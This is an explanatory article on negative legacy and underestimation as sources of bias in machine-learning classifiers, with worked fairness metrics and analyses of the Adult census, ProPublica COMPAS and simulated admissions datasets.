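# Negative Legacy and Underestimation: Two Sources of Bias in Machine-Learning Systems

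## The two sources of bias and how each is measured

Negative legacy and underestimation are two sources of unfairness in machine-learning systems that make predictions about people. Negative legacy is unfairness already in the training data, the past records a system learns from. Underestimation arises during learning and causes the finished model to predict a desirable outcome, such as a repaid loan, for some group less often than that outcome occurs in the group's records. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012) defined both terms in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*. Later researchers have changed what each term covers.

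Either source can lead a bank's model to turn down too many women, but the repairs differ. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates the difference with two hypothetical engineers. One has built a smile detector that misses more smiles among women than among men, and it improves when she collects more pictures of women. Her co-worker has a model that rates women as less suitable for a job, and it does not improve when he collects more records of women. His labels are ratings by human assessors who marked women down, and further ratings from the same assessors have the same fault.

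### Learning from labelled records

Both sources of bias arise in supervised classification, in which a program learns from examples to sort new cases into classes. A developer gathers records of people. Each record holds features, such as income, job and address, and a label, the outcome to predict, such as repaid or defaulted, hired or rejected. A learning algorithm then searches for a rule, called the model, that predicts the labels from the features. The developer holds back some records from training as test data, to check how well the model predicts new cases. Many models output a probability, so the developer must also choose a threshold above which the prediction counts as yes.

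The records can be biased in two ways. Label bias is systematic error in the recorded outcomes of one group, such as when its good borrowers are recorded as bad ones. Sampling bias occurs when people from one group, or people with one outcome, make up a smaller share of the data than of the population.

The groups differ in a sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race that should not put anyone at a disadvantage. The disadvantaged group is the one the bias works against. Deleting the sensitive attribute from the records is not enough to protect that group, because other inputs can reveal the attribute. For example, if people of one race mostly live in one district, their address is a proxy feature for race, and a model that uses it can treat them differently without any record of race. Kamishima and colleagues call this a red-lining effect, after the old practice of drawing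 red lines on maps around neighbourhoods where many minority people lived.

An overfitted model has learned noise in its training data, so it makes few errors on that data and more on the test data. An underfitted model is too simple or too restricted to capture patterns that are in the training data. Regularisation, which is standard practice, keeps a model simple so that it does not fit noise, for instance by capping the size of a decision tree or the weights in a neural network. Cunningham and Delany (2020) point out in *Underestimation Bias and Underfitting in Machine Learning* that when only a handful of a small group's members have the good outcome, too much regularisation leads a model to fail to capture those few cases.

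The word "bias" causes confusion here because in statistics it means a systematic error in a method of estimation, with no moral judgment implied. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a paper on the concepts behind algorithmic bias, credits Friedman and Nissenbaum with separating that neutral sense in 1996 from "bias of moral import", by which they meant unfair discrimination. Negative legacy and underestimation concern the moral sense. The two senses are connected, though, because regularisation accepts some statistical bias in exchange for more stable predictions, and the resulting errors may fall mostly on one group.

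Even researchers who agree on the moral sense of "bias" use the word for different things. *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that some mean a model that is less accurate for one group, while others mean a model that predicts different outcomes for different groups. A model can have either fault without the other. *Fuck the Algorithm* cautions that where a bias sits in a system is a separate question from who is responsible for it. Negative legacy and underestimation describe where a bias sits, so a bank that trains a model on its own unfair refusals may be just as much to blame as one that regularises carelessly.

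### From three causes to two

The 2012 taxonomy by Kamishima and colleagues listed three causes of bias: prejudice, underestimation and negative legacy. Prejudice meant a statistical dependence between the sensitive attribute and other variables, and it was divided into direct, indirect and latent forms. In direct prejudice, the model uses the sensitive attribute as an input. In indirect prejudice, the predictions depend on the attribute although the model never receives it. Suppose that a feature X determines both the outcome Y and the group S, apart from random noise: Y = X + noise, and S = X + different noise. A model that predicts Y from X alone does not use S, but its predictions correlate with S because both depend on X. In latent prejudice, an input depends on the sensitive attribute but the outcome does not.

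In 2012, Kamishima and colleagues used "negative legacy" to mean only unfair sampling or labelling in the training data, though the term later broadened. They gave the example of a bank. If the bank has refused credit to minority applicants without assessing them, its records contain few of those applicants. If it has assessed them and rejected some it should have approved, its records label those people wrongly. The missing applicants are hard to detect from the training data alone, and wrong labels are hard to find and correct. A small set of fairly labelled records would help, because the developer could use it to correct the rest. Without such a set, the researchers thought little could be done about negative legacy, and they built their remedy for indirect prejudice instead.

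The bank's two faults can occur together. A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, a problem that Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) discuss as "selective labels" in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*. The lender can trust its past decisions and assume that no rejected applicant would have repaid, but Mitchell and colleagues think such assumptions are unlikely to hold. A lender that makes this assumption replaces every missing outcome with a label, and that label is wrong for each rejected applicant who would have repaid.

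In their 2012 paper, Kamishima and colleagues used "underestimation" to describe unfairness that arises because training data is finite. An algorithm that would make fair decisions with unlimited examples may not converge when trained on a limited set, and its decisions may be more unfair than the sample it learned from. They noted that fairness in the limit of infinite data may be adequate mathematically but not socially.

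Eight years later, Cunningham and Delany cut the list to two by dropping prejudice as a separate heading. They widened negative legacy to include "discriminatory practices in the past" along with poor sampling and incorrect labelling. They defined underestimation as the under-prediction of an infrequent outcome for the minority group, which can occur when a classifier underfits. They attribute the link with underfitting to Kamishima and colleagues, whose definition concerns a model that has not converged on finite data. The attribution still has some basis. In the 2012 paper, Kamishima and colleagues attributed a classifier's widening of the gap between men and women in census income records to the preference for simple rules, which leads classifiers to discard infrequent patterns. Cunningham and Delany make a similar point about regularisation.

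The change of meaning matters for the remedy. Underestimation that comes from too few examples should shrink as the developer adds more, but a model too restricted to represent a rare pattern will keep missing it however many records are added. The two causes are hard to separate in practice because a developer with few records has more reason to regularise, and Cunningham and Delany attribute underestimation to a combination of poor coverage and restricted capacity. Blanzeisky and Cunningham (2021), in *Algorithmic Factors Influencing Bias in Machine Learning*, later defined negative legacy as undesirable patterns in historic data and underestimation as the algorithm's failure to pick up patterns that are there, which covers both readings.

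Negative legacy and underestimation are hard to tell apart when a group is scarce in the data. Suresh and Guttag point out that a group making up 5% of the population will probably get a less reliable model even if the sample mirrors the population exactly. The sampling is fair, so the bias looks like underestimation. If the group makes up 20% of the population but only 5% of the data, the sampling is at fault and the bias is negative legacy. The group is 5% of the data in both cases, so distinguishing them requires knowing its share of the population. More records of the group would help in either case.

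Other taxonomies have more categories. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists nine sources of bias, including historical, measurement, labelling and learning bias. The first three of these four fall under negative legacy in its wider sense, and learning bias, which arises in the model itself, is closest to underestimation. The two-source scheme is less detailed, but it gives developers a question they can at least begin to test, which is whether the model reproduces its data.

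### Wrong labels and accurate records of injustice

Once negative legacy includes past discrimination, it covers two problems that need different treatment. Mitchell and colleagues call them statistical bias, where the data misdescribe the world, and societal bias, where the data correctly describe a world that was unjust. Their example of statistical bias is a credit file that counts only loans from formal banks. Immigrant communities have historically borrowed more through informal lending, so the file understates how reliably their members repay. Their example of societal bias is crime data. Even perfectly measured crime data would be morally biased, because they would reflect society's choices about what to define as a crime.

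Housing data can have societal bias, statistical bias, or both at once. Redlining put people in different homes from the ones they would have had without racial discrimination, which *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) classes as societal bias. If the records also misstated where people lived, for instance because some groups reported their housing less fully, that mismatch would be statistical bias.

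A developer can in principle correct a wrong label by finding out the truth, but this doesn't help when the data accurately record an injustice. If one group repaid fewer loans because employers had underpaid its members for decades, changing "defaulted" to "repaid" would falsify the record. Someone must instead decide what the model ought to do, and data cannot settle that. Suresh and Guttag give the example of an image search for "CEO" in 2018, when women headed 5% of the Fortune 500 companies. Results that showed 5% women would have matched that share, but Google chose to show more. Suresh and Guttag hold that the people affected should have a say in such choices. Mitchell and colleagues warn that societal bias may have no technical solution.

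The same label can be accurate or inaccurate, depending on what the developer takes it to measure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses an Amazon recruiting tool as its model example of data that faithfully record an unjust world. The tool had learned from a history of men being hired, and it treated the word "women's" on an application as a sign of rejection. The data may have been a flawless record of whom the company hired, but they were wrong about who would have done the job well wherever recruiters had passed over an able woman. So calling a dataset's labels accurate means little without saying what they are supposed to measure.

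People can also disagree in good faith about whether an accurate difference is a bias. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines historical bias as a dependence on a sensitive characteristic where "in principle" there should be none. Someone who takes the observed data at face value will regard the differences in them as legitimate grounds for unequal outcomes, while someone who thinks past discrimination produced those differences will not. They could therefore disagree about whether a dataset contains negative legacy even if they agree on every figure in it.

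### Measuring the gap

Five measures recur in research on the two sources. The following loan example, with invented numbers, illustrates them. In it, a bank receives applications from 1,000 minority applicants and 1,000 majority applicants, and 300 in each group would repay a loan. Because of past unfair refusals, the bank's records show only 200 of the minority applicants as good borrowers, and a model trained on those records approves 120. The records show all 300 of the majority applicants who would repay as good borrowers, and the model approves all 300.

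The Calders–Verwer score is the favoured group's rate of the desirable outcome minus the disadvantaged group's rate, or P(Ŷ = 1 | favoured) − P(Ŷ = 1 | disadvantaged), where Ŷ = 1 is a predicted good outcome. Calders and Verwer introduced it in *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification*, a study prompted by datasets whose labels came from a biased decision process. The bank's score is 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18, and equal treatment by this standard would give 0. An analyst can also apply the formula to the recorded labels. For the bank, this gives 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, so the gap is wider in the model's predictions than in its training data, an effect known as bias amplification. *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems* (2024) defines demographic parity as the absolute value of the same difference.

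The disparate impact ratio uses the same two rates as the Calders–Verwer score but divides them instead of subtracting: P(Ŷ = 1 | disadvantaged) / P(Ŷ = 1 | favoured). For the bank it is 0.12 / 0.30 = 0.40. The usual benchmark is 0.8, known as the 80% or four-fifths rule, which *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) traces to the US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under those guidelines, a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate counts as a sign of adverse impact. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman et al., 2014) brought a generalised form of the rule into machine learning.

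The four-fifths ratio is not a legal test, although software often presents it as one. The legal doctrine of disparate impact grew out of a 1971 Supreme Court decision against Duke Power, whose diploma requirement kept many Black employees from promotion and had little to do with job performance. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) explains that a claimant needs statistical evidence and a causal link to the practice in question, that the employer may then offer a defence, and that significance tests carry more weight as evidence than the four-fifths ratio. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, shows that comparing a single ratio with a fixed threshold raises false alarms in small groups, where chance alone moves the rates a great deal, and can miss real disparities in large ones.

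The rule's official standing is also in doubt because the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind its interpretive part of the guidelines. The National Law Review reports that final action is projected for November 2026, taking effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposed rescission has gone to the White House for review. Researchers can keep using 0.8 as a yardstick whatever happens to the guidelines, but they should not rely on it as law.

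Neither the difference nor the ratio shows where a gap comes from. Blanzeisky and Cunningham (2021) make this criticism of disparate impact in *Using Pareto Simulated Annealing to Address Algorithmic Bias in Machine Learning*, and it also applies to the Calders–Verwer score on predictions. Cunningham and Delany devised the underestimation score to isolate the algorithm's share. It divides the predicted rate of the good outcome in one group by the recorded rate in the same group: P(Ŷ = 1 | disadvantaged) / P(Y = 1 | disadvantaged). The bank's score is 120 / 200 = 0.60. A score of 1 means that the model predicts the outcome as often as it appears in the data, a score below 1 means under-prediction, and there is no upper limit. *Systematic Bias in Sample Inference and its Effect on Machine Learning* (2023) uses the shortfall as a share of the recorded rate, which is 1 minus the underestimation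 score, or 0.40 for the bank.

With the underestimation score in hand, the bank's total shortfall splits into two factors:

120/300 = (200/300) × (120/200)

The left side is the share of deserved approvals, by number, that minority applicants receive, which is 40%. The factor 200/300 reflects the loss through negative legacy, and 120/200 is the underestimation score. If the bank corrects only underestimation, the model approves 200 minority applicants, still 100 fewer than the number who deserve approval. Blanzeisky and Cunningham write that a model that reflects its data faithfully may still be unfair because of negative legacy.

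The equation is an accounting identity, and its factors are not independent causes. Wrong labels make good minority borrowers rarer in the data, and rarity is one of the conditions under which a regularised model under-predicts. Correcting the labels might therefore raise the underestimation score as well. The bank can calculate 120/200 from its own files, but 200/300 depends on knowing how many applicants would have repaid, so underestimation is much easier to measure than negative legacy. Published work may overstate the importance of underestimation as a result. Cunningham and Delany think the data are the root of the problem in most cases.

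Kamishima and colleagues had proposed a different gauge, the underestimation index. It compares the whole table of outcomes by group in the training data with the table that the model produces, using the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie. If P̃(y, s) is the share of training records with outcome y and group s, and P̂(y, s) is the corresponding share according to the model, then

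index = √(1 − Σ √(P̂(y, s) × P̃(y, s)))

where the sum runs over every combination of outcome and group. Identical tables give 0 and tables with no overlap give 1. For the bank, if the model's decisions supply P̂, the index is about 0.055.

The index doesn't show whether a model approves too many or too few people relative to the records. A model that approved 200 minority applicants where the records held 120 good ones would also get 0.055. A deliberate correction raises the index too. In the team's test on census records, a remedy that cut the Calders–Verwer score from 0.189 to 0.050 raised the index from 0.040 to 0.212. The index's definition also uses the model's probabilities, while the underestimation score counts yes-or-no predictions, and the two can give different results. Suppose the records show that 20% of a group repaid their loans, and a model gives every member a 20% chance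 of repaying. The probabilities match the recorded rate exactly, but a bank that approves only applicants above 50% would approve nobody in the group.

The last measure, the equal opportunity gap, is the difference between two groups in the share of truly positive people, those who deserve the good outcome, whom the model marks positive. Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced the underlying criterion in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), and *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) states it as a requirement that this share, the true positive rate, be the same for every group. "Truly positive" almost always means positive according to the recorded labels, which is a serious weakness where negative legacy is present. The table shows the bank's measures as approvals of minority applicants rise from 120 to 200 to 300. It assumes that every approval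 goes to someone who would repay, starting with those whom the records show as good.

| Measure | 120 approved | 200 approved | 300 approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calders–Verwer score | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Underestimation score | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Underestimation index | 0.055 | 0 | 0.058 |
| Equal opportunity gap, by the bank's records | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
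| Equal opportunity gap, by actual repayment | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0 |

At 200 approvals, a third of the minority applicants who would repay still don't get a loan, but an auditor who trusted the records would find no underestimation and no equal opportunity gap. At 300 approvals, every applicant who would repay gets a loan, yet the model over-predicts by half according to the underestimation score, and the underestimation index is slightly worse than it was at 120 approvals. Both measures compare the model's predictions with the records, and a model has to depart from faulty records to overcome them.

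All of this assumes that the loans go to people who would repay, which the counts alone cannot show. Cunningham and Delany state that their score ignores whether individual predictions are correct, so a loan to someone who will default offsets a refusal to someone who would have repaid. If the bank had picked its 120 minority borrowers at random, about 36 of them would repay, and the underestimation score would still be 0.60. The true positive rate, measured against actual repayment, would fall from 40% to 12%.

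## Census income and reoffending data, where both biases appear

Fairness researchers use Adult, a set of American census records, more than any other dataset. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 558 papers and found Adult in 118 of them. The second most used, in 81 papers, was the set of court records that the news organisation ProPublica compiled in 2016 to audit COMPAS, a commercial program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. Both datasets contain faults, and some algorithms add errors of their own.

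### One dataset, two algorithms

The Adult dataset describes 48,842 people who answered the US Current Population Survey in March 1994. Each record lists attributes such as age, sex, race, education and occupation, and the label is whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. A third of the people are women. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women were high earners, so high-earning women account for 4% of the records. The Calders–Verwer score of the labels is 0.19.

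A naive Bayes classifier trained on these records amplifies the bias, raising the score to 0.34, according to figures Kamishima and colleagues took from Calders and Verwer. Removing sex from the inputs lowers the score only to 0.28, because other inputs act as proxies for sex. Naive Bayes treats every feature as a separate piece of evidence about the outcome. Education and occupation overlap, so it counts some of the same evidence twice and becomes overconfident. Logistic regression sets all the feature weights jointly, which largely avoids the double counting. When Kamishima and colleagues ran both methods on 16,281 of the records, logistic regression gave a score of 0.189, the same gap as in the data, so it did not amplify the bias.

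| Method | Accuracy | Calders–Verwer score | Underestimation index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 85.1% | 0.189 | 0.040 |
| Logistic regression, sex removed | 85.0% | 0.184 | 0.039 |
| Naive Bayes | 82.2% | 0.332 | 0.068 |
| Naive Bayes, sex removed | 82.6% | 0.267 | 0.043 |
| Fairness regulariser, strength 5 | 84.2% | 0.143 | 0.088 |
| Fairness regulariser, strength 15 | 80.1% | 0.050 | 0.212 |
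| Fairness regulariser, strength 30 | 76.9% | 0.010 | 0.191 |
| Calders and Verwer's corrected naive Bayes | 81.3% | −0.002 | 0.082 |

A model can leave the gap unchanged without reproducing its data. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2017), in *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*, repeated the comparison on 15,696 Adult records, this time giving the ordinary classifiers no information about sex. They also reported the overall share of people each model predicted to be high earners. If women are again a third of the records, we can use that share and the Calders–Verwer score to calculate approximate rates for each sex.

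| | Everyone | Women (approx.) | Men (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded high earners | 23.5% | 11% | 30% |
| Predicted by naive Bayes | 32.3% | 9% | 44% |
| Predicted by logistic regression | 18.5% | 7% | 24% |
| Predicted with the fairness regulariser, strength 30 | 5.0% | 1% | 7% |

Naive Bayes widened the gap mainly by over-predicting high incomes among men. Logistic regression under-predicted high incomes for both sexes by a similar number of percentage points, which left the gap almost unchanged, but the shortfall was proportionally larger for women. Logistic regression therefore underestimated women more, with an underestimation score of about 0.6, compared with about 0.8 for naive Bayes.

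Kamishima and colleagues' 2012 explanation was that classifiers discard infrequent patterns, such as high-earning women. This could account for the shortfall under logistic regression, but it accounts for little of the wider gap between men and women under naive Bayes, where the rate for women fell by about 2 points and the rate for men rose by about 14.

### How the fairness regulariser closed the gap

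The fairness regulariser is an extra term in the objective that logistic regression minimises. It penalises the mutual information between the prediction and sex, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. The developer sets the strength of the penalty. At strength 15, the gap shrank but the underestimation index rose more than fivefold, partly because even desired departures from the records raise the index.

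Closing the gap requires some departure from the recorded data. A model that predicted high incomes for 24% of women and 24% of men would close it while keeping the overall share of high earners as recorded, and its underestimation index would be about 0.08. Calders and Verwer's corrected version of naive Bayes came close to this, with a score of −0.002 and an index of 0.082. It trains a separate naive Bayes model for each sex, then adjusts the assumed share of high earners in each until the gap disappears. If the models predict too few high earners overall, it raises the share for women; otherwise, it lowers the share for men.

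The regulariser's index of 0.212 is much higher than 0.08, though part of the gap remained. A model that predicted high incomes for 1% of women and 6% of men would produce roughly the same score and index as the regulariser, and the 2017 results suggest a similar pattern. At strength 30, the regulariser predicted high incomes for 5.0% of people, when 23.5% had them. It made predictions for the sexes more equal largely by predicting a low income for almost everyone. In the 2012 test, its accuracy at that strength was 76.9%, barely above the 76% a model would get by always predicting a low income. If these predictions decided who got a loan, hardly any women would benefit from the correction.

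Kamishima and colleagues traced the problem to applying the penalty to the model's probabilities rather than to its yes-or-no predictions. The model predicted a high income when the probability was above one half, and two groups with equal average probabilities can have very different shares above that threshold. When the researchers applied the penalty to the predictions instead, the model predicted high incomes for 24.1% of people, the score fell to 0.008, and accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 81.4% for the original penalty. The problem therefore came from how they had implemented the penalty rather than from the aim of equal rates.

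### Five trees and fifty

Cunningham and Delany used Adult to test whether underfitting causes underestimation. They trained two gradient boosting models, which add up small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. One model had 5 trees and the other had 50, and their accuracies were 85% and 86%. Both predicted too few high earners, especially among women, but the smaller model was further off. It predicted that 6% of women were high earners when the records showed 11%, an underestimation score of about 0.55.

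This failure has little effect on accuracy because it involves so few records. Five percentage points of a group that makes up a third of the data is less than 2% of all records. A developer who chose between the models on accuracy alone might reasonably take the smaller one, since it is simpler and only a point less accurate. In this test, the larger model was both more accurate and closer to the recorded rate, so reducing underestimation didn't require giving up accuracy. The labels were identical in both runs, so the difference between the models can't come from negative legacy.

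The researchers then compared seven common classifiers on two much smaller datasets, one of 403 students and one of 440 wholesale customers. Neither had a suitable sensitive attribute, so they invented one by assigning 15% of the people with the good outcome and 30% of everyone else to the disadvantaged group. Logistic regression, naive Bayes, a neural network and a nearest-neighbour classifier all under-predicted the good outcome, more severely for the invented group. A decision tree, a random forest (which averages many trees) and gradient boosting did not under-predict it.

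This result is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers left nearly all the software's settings at their defaults, and they warn that tuning could improve the four weaker methods and that regularising a tree could make it underestimate too. Their percentages also imply that the invented group had only about 16 people with the good outcome in the student data and 21 in the customer data, before the split into training and test records. With perhaps ten such people in each test set, changing one prediction moves the underestimation score by about 0.1.

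A further test on the same two datasets is easier to interpret because it varied one setting at a time. The researchers increased the penalty on large weights in the neural network until it underfitted. When the invented group made up 30% of both outcomes, the network under-predicted the good outcome about equally for the group and overall. When the group made up 15% of the good outcome, the same penalty made the network under-predict that outcome more for the group than overall. Underfitting alone therefore caused a general shortfall, and the group's low recorded rate made the shortfall larger for that group.

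### Reoffending, where the rare outcome is the bad one

ProPublica's records cover defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom officials scored with COMPAS in 2013 and 2014. The label is whether a person reoffended within two years. Cunningham and Delany trained their own decision trees on 7,214 of the records, using seven features, rather than studying the COMPAS scores. White defendants made up 34% of the data. In the records, 39% of them reoffended, compared with 48% of everyone else.

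A decision tree uses a series of questions to sort people into final categories, called leaves, and makes the same prediction for everyone in a leaf. One of the trees had 30 leaves and the other had 1,349. The small tree was more accurate on the test data, but it under-predicted reoffending, most of all for white defendants. Here the rarer outcome is undesirable, so underestimating it for a group favours that group. A court that relied on the small tree would treat too many white defendants as low risk, which would disadvantage the other defendants, most of whom were Black. An underestimation score below 1 therefore shows which way the predictions err, but whether the error harms the group depends on whether the outcome is desirable.

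The small tree can be more accurate and still underestimate more because the seven features are weak predictors of reoffending. If 39% of a group reoffend and the features don't help predict which members will, the most accurate rule is to predict that nobody will. This rule is right 61% of the time but has an underestimation score of 0. A rule that copied the outcome of another member picked at random would predict reoffending for 39% of the group, a perfect score of 1, but would be right only about 52% of the time (0.39² + 0.61²). A small tree resembles the first rule, since each leaf holds many people and predicts their majority outcome. White defendants had the lower recorded rate of reoffending, so more of them would fall into leaves where most people had not reoffended.

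The large tree is closer to the second rule. With about 4,800 training records and 1,349 leaves, it had fewer than four records per leaf on average, so its predictions largely copied the outcomes of a few similar people. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) studied models that fit their training data perfectly and found that they tend to reproduce the recorded mix of labels within any group they can recognise. In one experiment, they labelled 30% of cat pictures as "object" instead of "animal". An image classifier trained on those labels classified roughly 30% of new cats as objects, although the labels did not identify which pictures showed cats. Decision trees grown until each leaf held one record did much the same with DNA sequences. The researchers proved a version of this for nearest-neighbour classifiers and left the general rule as a conjecture.

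This behaviour removes underestimation but passes on negative legacy, because a model that reproduces the mix of labels also reproduces the wrong ones, as in the cat example. It can also reduce accuracy. The large tree predicted the number of white reoffenders more closely but made more mistakes about individuals overall.

### An inflated reoffending rate

The ProPublica labels have at least two kinds of negative legacy. The first is label bias. As Fabris and colleagues point out, the labels record new arrests, and the police do not catch everyone who reoffends. If officers patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, residents there are more likely to be arrested again for the same behaviour, and part of the recorded difference between racial groups will come from policing.

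The second is sampling bias, which came from ProPublica's processing. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the journalists had dropped people they could not follow for two years only if those people had not reoffended, so they kept 998 reoffenders whom the same rule should have excluded. Barenstein's correction lowers the reoffending rate in the file from 45.1% to 36.2% overall, from 39% to 30% for white defendants, and from 51% to 43% for Black defendants.

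Cunningham and Delany's 7,214 records match the uncorrected file in number and reoffending rate. A tree that predicted reoffending for 30% of white defendants would have an underestimation score of 0.77 by the uncorrected records and 1.00 by the corrected ones. Some of the under-prediction they measured may therefore have cancelled out an error in the data. The comparison between their two trees still holds because both used the same records, but the measured size of either tree's shortfall isn't reliable.

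The error also affects estimates of bias in COMPAS itself. If medium and high risk scores count as predictions of reoffending, Barenstein's figures imply that COMPAS had an underestimation score of about 0.9 for white defendants in the original file and about 1 in the corrected file, so the apparent underestimation disappears. For Black defendants, the score rises from about 1.1 to 1.3, a larger over-prediction. ProPublica's best-known finding still holds because it concerned people who did not reoffend, and the error did not affect their data. COMPAS rated 45% of the Black defendants in this group as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of the white defendants.

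### Is the income gap a bias at all?

Cunningham and Delany see "clear evidence of Negative Legacy" in Adult, but its labels come from survey answers about income, and no assessor marked a high-earning woman as a low earner. Calders and Verwer designed their corrections in *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification* for biased decisions. Some of the survey answers are surely wrong, since Fabris and colleagues report that people tend to under-report their income in household surveys. That alone doesn't show that women's incomes are understated more than men's.

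The labels offer little proof of negative legacy under the narrow 2012 definition. A pay gap caused by employers would qualify under the wider definition, but the dataset can't show how much of the gap employers caused. Whatever the cause, predicting a high income for a woman who has a low one doesn't raise her pay. Closing the gap in predictions between men and women makes sense only if the prediction is a proxy for something else, such as who deserves a loan or a job, and Adult has no label for that.

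Kamishima and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that requiring equal rates across groups assumes the labels may be unfair. To test whether their corrections recovered fair labels, they had to generate artificial data in which they knew the fair label for each of 10,000 people. Ordinary logistic regression matched 98.4% of the unfair labels and 89.4% of the fair ones. It matched 92.2% of the fair labels when each group had a separate threshold, set to equalize the groups' rates. The correction helped, but the researchers had built the data so that fair labels were independent of the sensitive attribute, as the method assumes.

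If 11% of women in Adult had high incomes and a model predicts 6%, the model underestimates women's incomes whether or not those incomes were fair. A lender that used it to estimate what applicants earn would treat some high-earning women as low earners. Adult is therefore better evidence of bias that algorithms introduce than of bias in labels.

### Retiring Adult

Another objection, which also applies to the underestimation results, is that the $50,000 threshold is extreme (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021, *Retiring Adult*). In 1994 the median US income was $26,000, and $50,000 was the 76th percentile overall and the 89th among women. A model can therefore be right about nearly nine in ten women by predicting that they all earn less than $50,000. Logistic regression was more accurate for women (92.7%) than overall (85%), the reverse of the usual pattern for disadvantaged groups.

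Ding and colleagues rebuilt the dataset from the original survey with the actual incomes, and varied the threshold between $6,000 and about $70,000. The gaps between groups changed substantially in size, as did the accuracy lost by removing them. Equalising the groups' rates reduced accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000. The study did not calculate underestimation scores, but a rare outcome is one of the conditions for under-prediction, so a lower threshold would probably have shown less of it among women. The 6% against 11% in Cunningham and Delany's test is therefore not necessarily typical of income data.

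As a replacement, the team released a set of prediction tasks built from the American Community Survey, with a software package called folktables to load them. The successor to Adult, ACSIncome, has about 1.66 million records for 2018 alone. The other tasks concern employment, public health insurance, moving house and commuting time. Like Adult, all the tasks use only US data, and they cover every state for each year from 2014 to 2018. ACSIncome keeps Adult's $50,000 threshold for comparison, though users can choose others. About 37% of its records exceed that threshold, a larger share than in Adult, because of inflation and a different selection of people.

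The new records also allow a rough test of whether more data eliminates underestimation, as the 2012 definition would suggest. Ding and colleagues trained the same kind of model on the rebuilt 1994 data, with 49,531 records, and on about 1.6 million records from 2018. The equal opportunity gap between white and Black people was 11.5 points with the 1994 data and 14.8 with the 2018 data. The comparison is not controlled, because the surveys and years differ, but a shortage of records can hardly explain a gap that persists with 30 times as many. The researchers attribute the gap to lasting social inequality and to the irreducible error in predicting income, since the inputs do not determine what a person earns.

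Researchers still use Adult and the ProPublica data. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes these two datasets and a German credit dataset as a de facto benchmark, and uses all three alongside tasks from the new census data. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) uses the ProPublica data as its case study. Fabris and colleagues recommend choosing data that suit the problem, and they repeat a suggestion from other critics of the ProPublica data to use well-designed simulations, in which the researcher sets the true rates and can check a model against them.

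## A simulated admissions dataset: what makes a classifier under-predict

Simulations let researchers change one property of the data at a time, which they cannot do with census or court records. In *Algorithmic Factors Influencing Bias in Machine Learning*, Blanzeisky and Cunningham used 5,000 simulated college applicants to test four suspected causes of underestimation. All four made classifiers under-predict admissions for the disadvantaged group, which the researchers attribute to underfitting. However, a model that fits its data perfectly can also under-predict when its probabilities are converted into yes-or-no predictions.

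### The applicants and the four tests

Half the simulated applicants belong to a favoured group and half to a disadvantaged group. Each has an IQ score and a score on the SAT (a US college entrance test), and the label is whether they were admitted. The simulation draws IQ scores at random between 80 and 120, then draws SAT scores that depend on both IQ and group, with the favoured group scoring higher on average. Admission depends on the SAT score and chance, so the favoured group gets in more often. No applicant's label has been unfairly lowered, so there is no label bias. Whether the gap in admissions counts as negative legacy depends on the reason we imagine for the difference in SAT scores.

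The researchers trained seven standard classifiers on 70% of the records and calculated the disadvantaged group's underestimation score on the other 30%. They ran each experiment twenty times and reported the median. In most tests they chose each classifier's settings to maximise balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on admitted applicants and its accuracy on rejected applicants. By this measure, a model that rejects everyone scores only 50%, however rare admission is.

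To raise the irreducible error, the researchers added random noise to the applicants' numerical scores. As the noise grew, under-prediction got worse and balanced accuracy fell. They reason that when irreducible error is high (they give 25% as an example), only a fairly simple model will work on new cases, and a simple model misses the rarer outcome.

They tested regularisation on the four classifiers that have an explicit control for it: a decision tree, gradient boosting, a neural network and logistic regression. Stronger regularisation made all four under-predict more. Cunningham and Delany had seen the same effect in a neural network a year earlier.

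The researchers tested class imbalance and a scarce group together by varying the share of all applicants admitted from 10% to 30% and a quantity they call feature incidence from 10% to 50%. Their formula defines feature incidence as the disadvantaged group's own admission rate, but if that group is half of all applicants, its rate cannot reach 50% when only 10% of applicants are admitted. The term more plausibly means the group's share of the admitted applicants, with 50% as parity. Under-prediction was worst where both quantities were lowest. Under the more plausible definition, only about 50 of the 5,000 applicants there were both disadvantaged and admitted. About 15 of them would be in the test data, so a single prediction would change the score by about 0.07.

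In this last test, the group was scarce among successful applicants but not among applicants overall, so the test doesn't show what happens to a small group whose members succeed as often as everyone else. In Cunningham and Delany's network test, a group that made up 30% of the cases with each outcome fared about the same as everyone else.

### From probabilities to decisions

When the inputs don't tell people apart, the most accurate yes-or-no rule gives everyone the more common outcome, as in the earlier reoffending example. Suppose every member of a group has a 0.3 chance of success. A perfect model's probabilities are right on average, but the rule admits nobody, so its underestimation score is 0.

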